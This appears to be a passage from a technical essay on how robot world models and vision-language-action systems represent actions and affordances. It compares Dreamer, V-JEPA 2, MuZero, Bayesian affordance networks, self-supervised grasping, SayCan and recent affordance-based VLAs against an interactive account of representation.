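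Many researchers also require each transformation to act on the representation as a matrix. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) gives the formal version, in which each group has its own matrices acting on its own part of the latent state. In the grid, the agent can store each clock hand as the coordinates of its tip, (cos 120°x, sin 120°x), and a rotation matrix turns the hand. The plain column number x does not meet this requirement, because no multiplication turns 0 into 1.

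Some spatial transformations cannot be represented independently of each other. Turning a box forwards and then sideways leaves it in a different orientation from turning it sideways and then forwards. The axes of rotation therefore cannot each have an independent part of the representation, and the whole group of rotations has to share one part.

### Why still images are not enough

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that an agent cannot learn such a representation from still images alone. Suppose a second grid world has the same nine images, all equally common, and "up" works as before, but "right" moves the object one square right and one square up. In the original world, the disentangled parts are x and y. In the second, "right" changes both x and y, so the parts should be x and y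 − x, with y − x also wrapping round. A learner that saw only shuffled images would receive the same data in both worlds and could not know which representation to choose.

In practice, a learner might choose x and y anyway because its designers built in a preference for simple visual features. This would work in the original world, but the designers would have supplied the information that the images lacked. The argument therefore applies only to what the data alone can establish.

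A learner could also distinguish the two worlds from a recording of someone else's actions and their results, as long as the recording identified the actions, so this example shows less than the word "interaction" suggests. Acting for itself would let the learner choose informative actions and check its predictions. Terekhov and O'Regan cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten walked around while an apparatus carried another along the same path. Both saw similar scenes, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. The carried kitten saw the scene change but couldn't connect the changes to its own steps.

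A learner with access to actions still has to find both the representation f and a matrix ρ(g) for each action g. According to *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020), nobody had previously proposed a practical method for doing this. *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) trains a network on pairs of consecutive actions. The matrices must predict the latent state after each action, and the network must also reconstruct the observations.

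The second action makes it possible to prove that the matrices form a group. Suppose action g₁ followed by g₂ leads from observation o₁ to o₃, and that a single action g₃ has the same effect. If the matrices predict both cases correctly, then

ρ(g₃) f(o₁) = f(o₃) = ρ(g₂) ρ(g₁) f(o₁)

If this holds for every starting observation, the matrix for the combined action must equal the product of the other two, at least for the latent states that occur. In the grid, the matrix for moving two squares right must have the same effect as applying the matrix for one square twice. The proof assumes that training samples actions from the whole group, an assumption that *Homomorphism Autoencoder* acknowledges may be too strong in practice. A robot arm, for example, cannot usually jump straight to any position.

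### Actions that cannot be undone

Groups also require every action to have an inverse, which is a more serious limitation. The five-cell corridor already breaks this rule, because a move right ends in cell 5 from either cell 4 or cell 5. An equivariant representation would need

ρ(right) f(4) = f(5) and ρ(right) f(5) = f(5)

If ρ(right) has an inverse, these equations imply that f(4) = f(5), so the agent cannot tell the two cells apart. A single wall therefore prevents a group from describing the agent's actions exactly.

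Contact causes the same difficulty when a robot handles objects. If the robot moves its hand to the right through empty air, moving it back to the left undoes the change. If the hand pushes a block on the way, moving left brings back the hand but not the block. The robot could push the block back from the other side, but then the action that undoes the push depends on where everything is. Breakage is worse, because no action available to the robot will restore a smashed cup. Similarly, the toy block in Bickhard's example can be turned back after it is turned, but can't be restored after it is burned.

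It is possible to keep the idea that the representation should change as the world does without requiring inverses. For an action a, the agent can learn any function T_a such that

f(a·w) = T_a(f(w))

This covers walls, pushed blocks and broken cups, and it is the basic requirement of a world model that predicts in latent space. However, an agent could also meet this requirement by giving every state of the world the same representation, which T_a leaves unchanged. Its predictions would always be correct but would contain no information about the world.

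## What learned world models keep and discard

Engineers choose a training objective that encourages a world model's latent state to retain information, so that the model does not represent every state of the world identically. The objective is a quantity, called the loss, that training minimizes. Three common objectives are reconstructing the camera image, predicting a learned description of hidden or future video, and predicting reward.

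Suppose a robot arm faces a blue mug beside striped wallpaper, and leaf shadows flicker across the stripes. The robot earns a reward for lifting the mug, which may be empty or too full to lift, but the camera cannot see inside. A training objective sets only a minimum for what the latent state must keep, and a network may retain other details by accident.

### Reconstructing the image

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state consists of a memory, h, and a description of the present, z. At each step, the model does the following:

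1. It updates its memory from the previous state and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. It uses the memory to predict z_t before seeing the new image.
3. It calculates the actual z_t from the memory and the new image.
4. It uses h_t and z_t to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

The loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

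The first term penalises errors in step 4. The other two measure the gap between the predicted and actual probability distributions for z_t. L_dyn moves the prediction towards the actual description, while L_rep makes the description easier to predict. These two terms stop affecting training when the gap is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which reduces the incentive to make z predictable by removing information from it.

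*MuDreamer* (2024) points out that reconstruction forces all the information about the image through the latent state. In the mug scene, this includes the stripes, the shadows and the colour of the mug. Reconstruction also favours large things over small ones. If the wall fills 2,000 pixels and the mug's handle fills 20, the same average error per pixel adds 100 times as much to the loss for the wall as for the handle. A network with too little capacity could therefore reproduce the wall well but omit the handle.

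L_rep discourages the model from encoding the shadows, because the model cannot predict their flicker. Hafner and colleagues note that complex scenes contain details unnecessary for control, but that single pixels can matter in some games. They gave L_rep a small weight as a compromise, which let them use the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Whether the mug is full does not affect the image, but it does affect the reward. If the robot has just failed to lift the mug, keeping that fact in memory can help the model predict the reward.

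DreamerV3 benefits from learning to reconstruct whole images, including details such as wallpaper that may seem irrelevant. An experiment on 14 tasks stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, probably because every image provides something to learn, while many actions earn no reward.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which an updated edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as the most recent version of Dreamer. The method first trains a network to compress and reconstruct video frames, often with many patches hidden. It then freezes this network and trains a second one to predict the compressed frames that follow from actions. Finally, it trains a policy inside the model. Reconstruction therefore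 still determines what information is available to the later stages.

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. A vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction into actions, was built from the same recordings and obtained the pickaxe in 11% of games. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. In an earlier model, Oasis, they completed five, partly because Oasis added large structures that the player had not built.

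Dreamer 4's world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video. If a robot looked away from a mug for longer than that, the model would have no record of where the mug was, however well it had rendered the mug before.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes R2-Dreamer, one version of Dreamer with the image decoder removed. R2-Dreamer trains the latent state to match the encoder's summary of the current image, so the latent state has to keep the stripes only if that summary includes them.

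### Predicting a description of the video

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, does not reconstruct images at all. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained a predictor to supply the latent description of the missing patches. The loss is

‖P(m, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and m marks where the hidden patches are. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

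The remaining symbols, Ē and sg, help prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same description. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of E's weights. The stop-gradient operation, sg, makes training treat the target as fixed, so training cannot reduce the loss by directly changing the target to match the prediction. Together they make collapse less likely, but it remains possible because a constant description would still have a loss of zero.

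A more recent model, LeWorldModel, changes the loss itself to push the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). A constant description has no spread, so this loss penalises it. But states that track the wallpaper instead of the mug could also be well spread out.

Assran and colleagues argue that predicting descriptions lets a model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. In the mug scene, the encoder could drop the flickering shadows. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that such models learn which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", but the loss selects only for predictability. The stripes are highly predictable from the visible parts of the wall, so the loss encourages the encoder to keep them, and nothing in the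 loss makes the mug more important than the stripes.

Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" if an agent using it could perform as well as one using its full history of observations and actions. V-JEPA 2's training does not guarantee that its latent states meet this standard. If the handle is small and its angle is hard to infer from the rest of the video, the encoder might lose the information needed to grip it.

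### Planning with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2 for robot control, keeps the original encoder frozen and adds a new predictor trained on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor receives the encoder's description of each frame, along with the gripper's position and next movement, and predicts the description of the next frame. Training also penalises errors when the model predicts two steps ahead from its own first prediction.

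The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding the mug, and plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It samples many possible actions and predicts the description that each would produce.
3. It scores each action by how far the predicted description is from the goal's description.
4. It samples new actions around the best ones and repeats the process several times.
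5. It carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again.

This distance covers the whole picture, including the wall. If the shadows have moved since someone took the goal picture, they increase the distance by about the same amount for every action, so the robot may still choose the right one.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a VLA trained on demonstrations, after further training Octo on data from the same kind of robot.

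| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Picking up and placing the box succeeded more often than grasping it, even though picking it up requires grasping it. The two extra pictures of intermediate goals used in the pick-and-place trials may have helped, but with 20 trials the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

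A robot planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it took 16 seconds per action and, in the same laboratory, succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and the box 50%. The robot therefore did not need a model that could generate a realistic wall. But V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many actions in each round of planning, so the results do not isolate the effect of what the two latent states contained.

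### Predicting rewards and values

MuZero, a game-playing program, has no image to reconstruct and no description of the next frame to match. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it with three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the observations into a latent state, s⁰. The second predicts the reward r^k and next latent state s^k for each imagined action a^k. The third predicts which action the search will favor, p^k, and the value v^k, which is the total reward expected from then on. MuZero uses these functions to search through possible sequences of actions. Training compares the predicted rewards with those received, the predicted values with later rewards and value estimates, and the predicted actions with the results of the search.

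A robot trained this way could discard the stripes, the shadows and the mug's colour, since none of them affects the reward. It would need to keep the mug's position and anything it knew about whether the mug was full. The robot could give two arrangements of the table the same latent state if they led to the same rewards and choices after every sequence of actions.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this idea exact. Suppose v assigns a value to each state. The Bellman update gives a new value for state s, based on one step of policy π:

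(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same updates for every policy in a chosen set Π and every function in a chosen set V. These sets determine what the model may discard. If every function in V depends only on the mug and the gripper, a model of the robot's scene can ignore the shadows. Adding to V a function that equals 1 when a shadow covers the third stripe and 0 otherwise would force the model to predict that shadow. If every policy in Π lifts the mug by its handle, the model need not predict what happens when the gripper pushes the mug.

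*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers a related condition without the set V. The model must give the correct long-run value of every policy in Π, but it can still omit details that affect none of those values.

In practice, MuZero does not fully meet these conditions. He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each learned model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences would actually earn. The predictions were accurate for short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour.

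The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave poor estimates for the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a model that undervalues a better policy may steer the search away from it. A robot that had always lifted the mug by its handle could likewise misjudge the result of gripping the rim.

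He and colleagues then tested planning, replacing MuZero's value estimates with simulated play to see what the model contributed. Normally, MuZero's action preferences guide its search. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did much worse in Cart Pole than planning with the true rules. With guidance, it did better than the preferences alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The preferences seem to keep the search to actions whose results the model predicts well.

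The complete MuZero, with its value estimates, still performed much better with planning than without it. The experiments covered only three fairly simple environments, and the results may not apply to agents that add other objectives, such as predicting the next latent state. But the experiments do show that training on values does not guarantee a value-equivalent model.

### The next frame and the result of an action

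A model can predict video well and still be unable to tell a robot what its actions would do. Zhu distinguishes models that predict the next observation from past observations alone from models that also receive the action. The first kind averages over whatever people did in the training videos:

P(o′ | o) = Σ_a P(a | o) P(o′ | o, a)

A next-frame model predicts the next observation from what it has seen so far. Suppose that in household videos, a hand beside a mug picks it up nine times in ten and otherwise stays still, and the mug moves only when the hand picks it up. The model will give the mug a 0.9 chance of moving, which is correct for the videos. But if the hand belongs to a robot that keeps it still, the mug's chance of moving is 0.

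Dreamer 4 guards against a similar mistake. Its policy can use information from the world model, but the world model has no access to the policy's task. Otherwise, the world model might predict that the mug will rise because the task is to lift it, whatever the gripper does.

Internet videos seldom come with a record of actions. One solution is to train an inverse dynamics model on a smaller set of labelled recordings, so that it can infer the action that connects two frames. It can then be used to label other videos or identify actions that might produce a predicted future. But the predicted future may be impossible for the robot, since a two-finger gripper, for example, cannot copy every movement of a human hand.

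Latent-action models learn without action labels. One network looks at two successive frames and summarises the change between them in a short code, the latent action. Another predicts the second frame from the earlier frames and this code. If there are only eight codes, each carries at most 3 bits, far too few to copy the second frame. Training therefore favours codes for common changes, such as "the hand moves left". Zhu's example is Genie, which learned codes from unlabelled videos and let users control the video it generated.

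A latent action does not have to correspond to something an agent did. In the mug scene, a code might stand for the shadows moving across the wall, because the second network also has to predict that change. Even if a code stands for "the hand moves left", a robot still has to learn which motor command produces that movement.

Dreamer 4 avoids this problem by using some recordings with real actions. Its training data included all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 of them. The scores below show how closely its predictions matched real video, on a scale where 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is one trained with all of them. Dreamer 4 scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. When the training data included actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world, it scored 76% and 80% in two other worlds with very different scenery. It could therefore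 get most of what it needed from video without actions. However, the same keys and mouse movements work in all three worlds, so a robot with a different gripper would be a harder test.

### How the objectives fit the two accounts

In the mug scene, the three objectives give the latent state different reasons to keep each detail:

| Detail | Image reconstruction | Description prediction | Value prediction |
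|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wallpaper | Needed for the image | Useful because predictable | Not needed |
| Flickering shadows | Needed for the image, but hard to predict | Can be dropped | Not needed |
| Position of the mug | Needed, but a small part of the image | Useful if predictable | Needed for the reward |
| Whether the mug is full | Not needed for the image | Needed only if it affects the video | Needed for the reward |

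Reconstruction is closest to the encoding account, since the latent state works like a code that a decoder turns back into the image. Bickhard could object that the decoder only turns one set of signals into another, and that it takes a person to interpret the resulting image as a mug. But Dreamer's latent state must also support predictions about the outcomes of actions, which the interactive account emphasises.

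V-JEPA 2 is harder to classify because its two stages differ. Its encoder learns from video without actions, so its descriptions track regularities in the video. The later predictor uses these descriptions to predict the results of a robot's movements. A defender of the encoding account could say that the first stage creates the representations and the second uses them. On the interactive account, the descriptions would represent a mug only once they indicated what the robot could do with it.

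MuZero is the closest of the three to the interactive account. Like a predictive state representation, its latent state has to support predictions about sequences of actions, though mainly their rewards. But a predicted reward indicates little about what should happen along the way. If the robot expected a reward and received none, it could detect an error but not tell whether it had missed the mug or the mug was too heavy. MuZero's latent state may also correspond closely to the mug's position, because the reward depends on it.

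All of these models compare predictions with outcomes during training, but their agents may not use the comparison when they act. DreamerV3 predicts z_t before it receives each image, so it could measure its prediction error, but its policy receives the latent state without a separate error signal. V-JEPA 2-AC takes a new image after each action and plans again, which can correct a mistake without detecting it.

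Many robots also stop learning before they start work. Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, found that many applications of world models ran only in simulation or used a model trained beforehand. DreamerV3 and MuZero learn from their own actions during training, while Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC learn from recordings of other agents. Learning from recordings is safer than letting a half-trained robot experiment, but the recordings may not include the mistakes the robot will make.

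Some recent robots learn to predict video and choose actions in a single network, called a world-action model. According to Zhu, one such model, Fast-WAM, can choose actions without predicting future frames and still perform about as well as models that predict them. Learning to predict video may have shaped its latent state, but it can reach for a mug without generating a prediction that the result could contradict.

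## How robots learn affordances

A well-known definition of affordance in robotics has three parts: what the robot will act on, what it will do and what should follow. A prediction has to specify all three if the result is to be able to contradict it.

### Effect, entity and behaviour

Gibson's successors disagree about where affordances belong. According to Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Affordance*, Michael Turvey treats an affordance as a disposition of the environment, much as fragility is a disposition of glass, while Anthony Chemero locates it in the organism and environment together. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, also treat it as a relation and write it as

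(effect, (entity, behaviour))

The entity is whatever the robot perceives before it acts, the behaviour is one of its own routines, and the effect is the change that follows. A robot that has lifted a black can might store (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)). This describes one event, so the robot has to generalise by grouping interchangeable cases. If it can lift blue cans in the same way, colour doesn't matter and the entity becomes "any can". Different pairs of entity and behaviour can also produce the same effect, as when a person crosses a road by walking and a river by swimming. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson described learning in much the same way, as narrowing what we perceive to the minimum that specifies an affordance.

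Şahin and colleagues trace much of the dispute over affordances to a confusion of three perspectives. Suppose a small robot can push a ball. We can describe this as something the robot can do with balls, as something the ball offers to small robots, or as a fact about the robot and ball together. All three describe the same relation, so choosing between object, agent and relation is partly choosing where to record it. A robot needs the first description because it has to choose among its own behaviours. The formula therefore does not mention the robot, and another robot with a different hand cannot simply copy the record.

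However, Şahin and colleagues define an affordance as an *acquired* relation, whereas Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them. It seems better to say that the robot acquires a representation of an affordance, since what it has stored about the ball may be false. The formula works well as such a representation. It closely resembles Drescher's schemas, which link a context and an action to a result, and a robot can check it by carrying out the behaviour.

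### A robot that grasps, taps and touches

In *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* (2007), Montesano, Lopes and colleagues had a humanoid robot, Baltazar, learn such relations by handling objects. They gave a fuller account in *Learning Object Affordances* (2008). Baltazar could grasp, tap or touch balls and boxes. In each of about 300 trials, it recorded its action, the object's colour, shape and size, and several effects, including how fast the object moved and how long the hand stayed in contact with it. The system sorted each measurement into a few classes, such as small, medium and large.

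A Bayesian network represents each of these variables as a node. An arrow from shape to object speed means that the probabilities of different speeds depend on the shape. The probability of a whole trial is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows leading to it.

To learn the network, the robot first has to decide which arrows to include. It scores each possible set of arrows G against the data D:

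P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) P(G)

This score rises when an added arrow improves predictions and falls when it does not. An arrow from colour to speed, for example, would split the trials into smaller groups without making the speed any easier to predict. The learned network had no arrows from colour to the effects.

The robot estimates the probabilities mostly by counting. Suppose it has tapped small balls 20 times and they moved fast 16 times. There are three speed classes, and we add one imaginary case to each so that no count starts at zero. The estimated probability of fast movement is then (16 + 1) / (20 + 3), or about 0.74.

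The robot can use the same network to predict an effect by fixing the action and the object and calculating the probability of each outcome. It can also choose an action by comparing how likely each one is to produce the desired outcome. Suppose small balls move fast after 74% of taps, 30% of touches and 13% of grasps. To make a small ball roll away quickly, the robot should tap it. If the robot detects a small ball rolling away quickly but didn't detect the action that caused this, it can use Bayes' rule to infer the action. If all three actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action was a tap is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.30 + 0.13), or about 0.63.

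*Affordances, development and imitation* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, 2007) used these abilities for simple imitation games. Suppose a person taps a ball and it rolls away. A robot with a large box and a small ball in front of it can consider every pairing of action and object and choose the one most likely to produce the effect it saw. The robot copies the result of the person's action instead of the movement, so it does not need a humanlike arm.

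The method assumes that people's actions have the same effects as the robot's own. If a person's light touch sends a ball rolling as fast as the robot's tap does, the robot will probably mistake the touch for a tap. *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2007) extends the approach to learning whole tasks from demonstrations and discusses how an inaccurate affordance model can affect what the robot recognises.

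*A computational model of object affordances*, a later chapter by Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, says the robot learns an internal representation of how the world works relative to its own motor and perceptual skills. This is close to the interactive account, since the network links actions to outcomes that the robot can check. But designers chose the image processing, which sorts objects into balls and boxes before the robot acts on them. A defender of the encoding account could say that the robot represents a ball first and then learns what to expect from it. Bickhard would reply that "ball" only differentiates objects until the robot connects it with effects. On his view, the colour classes have no content for this robot, even though they correspond to real colours and the robot records them on every trial.

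### Fifty thousand grasps

Montesano's robot worked with few objects and a short list of features. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2016), Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta replaced the list with a neural network that learned directly from images. A Baxter robot tried to grasp objects on a table more than 50,000 times over 700 hours. After each attempt it lifted its gripper, and force sensors detected whether it was holding anything, so no person had to label the images.

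The network received a small patch of the image, centred on the point where the gripper would close. Each of its 18 outputs estimated the probability of success at one gripper angle, with the angles spaced 10 degrees apart. Each attempt tested only one angle, so training adjusted only the output for that angle. The network could therefore make different predictions for different actions on the same patch. For example, it could predict a high probability of success for closing the gripper across a marker pen and a low one for closing it along the pen's length.

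At first, the robot chose grasp positions and angles at random and succeeded about 8% of the time. Pinto and Gupta then used the partly trained network to choose grasps, which raised the success rate to about 38% and made the failures more informative. Tested on equal numbers of successful and failed grasps of new objects, the final network predicted the outcome correctly 79.5% of the time. When it chose grasps for the robot, 66% succeeded on new objects and 73% on objects from training.

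These rates show that a robot can learn useful expectations from its own results, although the expectations were narrow. A grasp counted as successful if something was in the gripper, so the network could not distinguish a firm hold on a cup from one that would spill the cup's contents.

### SayCan

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a system from Google and Everyday Robots that combines success estimates with a language model. A language model can suggest sensible ways to deal with a spilled drink, but it may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that does not have one.

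SayCan had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction i and a situation s, it chose the skill k with the highest value of

p(k | i) × p(success | s, k)

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. The second comes from a value function trained by reinforcement learning. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and later rewards are not discounted, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

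For example, suppose someone tells the robot about a spill while it is facing a table with an apple on it, and the only sponge is across the room. The scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Success estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" higher than "find a sponge", but the robot would probably fail to pick it up right away, so SayCan selects "find a sponge". It adds this step to the language model's text and scores the skills again. If "pick up the sponge" now gets 0.70 from the language model and 0.80 from the value function, the product is 0.56 and the robot reaches for the sponge.

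The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable plan for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the share of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The researchers attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. The language model sometimes stopped too early, such as after the robot had fetched one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple.

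SayCan's success estimates were less closely tied to the robot's own attempts than Pinto and Gupta's. Its value functions came from reinforcement learning in simulation, but the robot usually acted with other policies, trained on human demonstrations, because these worked better at the time. The researchers also acknowledged that SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimate. Once the robot had tried to pick up the sponge, the language model's text listed this step as done even if the gripper was empty, so the system did not use the evidence that its prediction was wrong.

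### Affordances inside vision-language-action models

Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, exclude systems like SayCan from vision-language-action models (VLAs) because they choose from ready-made skills. A VLA generates the motor commands itself, so it has no list of skills with a success estimate for each. Researchers have instead tried to improve VLAs by training them to find the part of the scene that matters for the task. Three similarly named systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

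**Afford-VLA.** Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Afford-VLA*, train the network to predict a mask, which marks the parts of the image where the robot should act. The network divides the image into small patches and scores each one for the current instruction. It then averages the visual features of the 16 highest-scoring patches and gives the result to the part of the network that generates actions:

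r = W · (1/16) Σ Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the list of features for a chosen patch, and W is a learned matrix that converts the average into a suitable format. The network first learns to match labelled masks. Later, training also adjusts the patch scores to reduce errors in the robot's predicted actions. Choosing exactly 16 patches is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block these adjustments, so training calculates them using a smooth approximation of that step.

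On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the same VLA succeeded 95.4% of the time without affordances and 97.4% with the full method. It succeeded 95.9% of the time when it predicted a mask but didn't pass it to the action generator, and 96.5% when the action generator received a mask from a separate model. The gains are small, partly because the original VLA rarely failed. In another simulated test, Afford-VLA stacked blocks 14.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the best competitor. Wang and colleagues suggest that stacking depends more on the path of the movement than on the point of contact.

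*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You et al., 2026) adds a module to π0, a widely used VLA. The module predicts what the target object looks like, where to touch it, and its three-dimensional shape and position. The part of the network that generates actions can use all three predictions. The module first learns from 8.8 million examples of objects and places to touch, taken from existing datasets. The whole network then learns from robot recordings, with affordance labels supplied by other AI models.

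A version of π0 trained on the same robot recordings but without affordances succeeded on 92.4% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 95.8% for AffordanceVLA. On CALVIN, where a simulated robot receives five instructions in a row, the version without affordances completed 3.93 on average, compared with 4.33 for AffordanceVLA. Another version made the same three predictions as AffordanceVLA, but no information passed between them inside the network. It scored 90.3% on LIBERO and 3.89 on CALVIN, slightly worse than the version without affordances. Whether affordance labels helped therefore depended on how the network combined them.

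Larger gains are harder to attribute to affordances. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and instruction wording, AffordanceVLA succeeded 62.9% of the time and the original π0 45.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement with moved cameras and altered robot positions to the additional recordings. A newer model without their module, π0.5, reached 84.2%. In tests with a real robot facing a drawer, AffordanceVLA followed the instruction to pick something up in 86.7% of trials and the instruction to close the drawer in all of them, compared with 46.7% and 40% for π0. The starting images were the same for both instructions, so the mask-like contact map may have helped connect the words to the right place. But there were only 15 trials per task, and this comparison also did not separate the effect of affordances from that of the extra data.

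**AffordVLA.** Kong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AffordVLA*, do not make the VLA predict a mask. They use a separate "teacher" to identify the relevant part of an object, such as the handle of a hammer, and train the VLA's twelfth layer (out of 18) to produce features similar to the teacher's. The loss is

L = L_action − 0.5 × (average cosine similarity)

The first term measures errors in the predicted actions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising the loss makes the features more alike. Engineers remove the teacher after training, so the robot runs almost as fast as before.

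On five simulated two-armed tasks, AffordVLA succeeded 61.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 28.8% in cluttered or visually altered ones. The best competitors reached 46.4% and 10.2%, but these were different models, so the margins do not measure the teacher's effect. In a direct comparison, training with the teacher raised success on several tasks and brought average success to 45% about 5,200 training steps sooner.

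| System | What the network learns | How it affects actions | Result without and with affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afford-VLA | A mask of where to act | Features of the chosen patches go to the action generator | LIBERO: 95.4% and 97.4% |
| AffordanceVLA | The target's appearance, contact points and 3D shape | The action generator uses all three predictions | LIBERO: 92.4% and 95.8% |
| AffordVLA | Features like those of an affordance model | Training changes a middle layer | 45% success about 5,200 steps sooner |

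Kong and colleagues also gave the teacher's mask directly to π0.5 as an extra image. This made the real robot worse at most of the eight tasks and cut its control rate from 12.5 to 4.8 updates per second. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a mask from outside the model helped. The most likely explanation is that the mask entered at different points. Kong and colleagues changed the input to a pretrained vision network, which may have disrupted what it had already learned, while Wang and colleagues used the mask to select features for the action generator.

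### Is a mask an anticipation?

A mask over a mug's handle shows the robot where to act, but it does not specify what should happen next. Training compares the mask with a label, so the mask counts as correct when it matches the label. If the handle is greasy and the gripper slips off, the mask still matches, and training on labels does not correct it. A robot with a suction cup would get the same mask, although it might do better on the mug's smooth side. On Bickhard's account, such a mask is another encoding. It corresponds to the part that people call the handle, and its content comes from the people who labelled it.

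Pinto and Gupta made a related criticism of human labels. People tend to mark the handle of a cup as the place to grasp it, even though a gripper could often hold the cup elsewhere. Liao and colleagues consider a network trained on pictures of stairs labelled "climbable" or "not climbable". After a failed climb, retraining on pictures of those stairs could correct the network. But they object that learning from labels does not explain how anyone discovers affordances in the first place, which they argue people do through success and failure. In their studies, participants judged how to operate unfamiliar knobs and buttons, and relied more on imagining possible movements when they were unsure. A simulated robot that learned similar tasks by trial and error showed some of the same trends, but people adapted faster.

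A success estimate learned from the robot's own attempts is much closer to an anticipation. Suppose the robot estimates that a grasp at a certain point and angle will succeed with probability 0.8. One failure is only weak evidence against the estimate, since one grasp in five should fail even if it is correct. But if the robot tries ten similar grasps and only two succeed, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because if it were correct, a result that bad would happen only about once in 13,000 sets of ten. The robot needs only its grip sensor to detect these failures. A defender of the encoding account could say that 0.8 corresponds to a fact, this gripper's success rate, and that seems right, but the robot can test this fact by attempting more grasps.

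The source of a robot's training data does not guarantee that the robot will test its predictions. Pinto and Gupta's network learned from outcomes, but with frozen weights and no monitor, it could lead a robot to repeat the same failure. Conversely, an affordance mask would become part of an anticipation if it were paired with an expected grip force.

The 2026 systems fall between these cases. Afford-VLA uses errors in predicted actions to adjust the mask, which ties the mask more closely to what the robot does. But these errors measure how far the predicted action is from a demonstrated movement, not whether the robot's own grasp worked. AffordanceVLA's training data includes a large set of simulated grasps. Their labels depend on physical outcomes, but for a simulated gripper rather than the robot that uses the network.

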